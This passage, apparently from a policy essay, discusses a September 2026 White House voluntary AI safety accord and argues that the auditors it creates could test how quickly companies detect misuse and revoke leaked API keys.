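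Audits under the White House accord of September 2026 will start sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

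Until those standards appear, outsiders can't know whether the auditors will examine bans and revoked keys. The government seems unlikely to require this. When the White House launched the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the companies could voluntarily include detection and response times in the standards. The auditors could begin with a seeded test of leaked keys, which needs no access to customers' conversations and would produce its first results within days.
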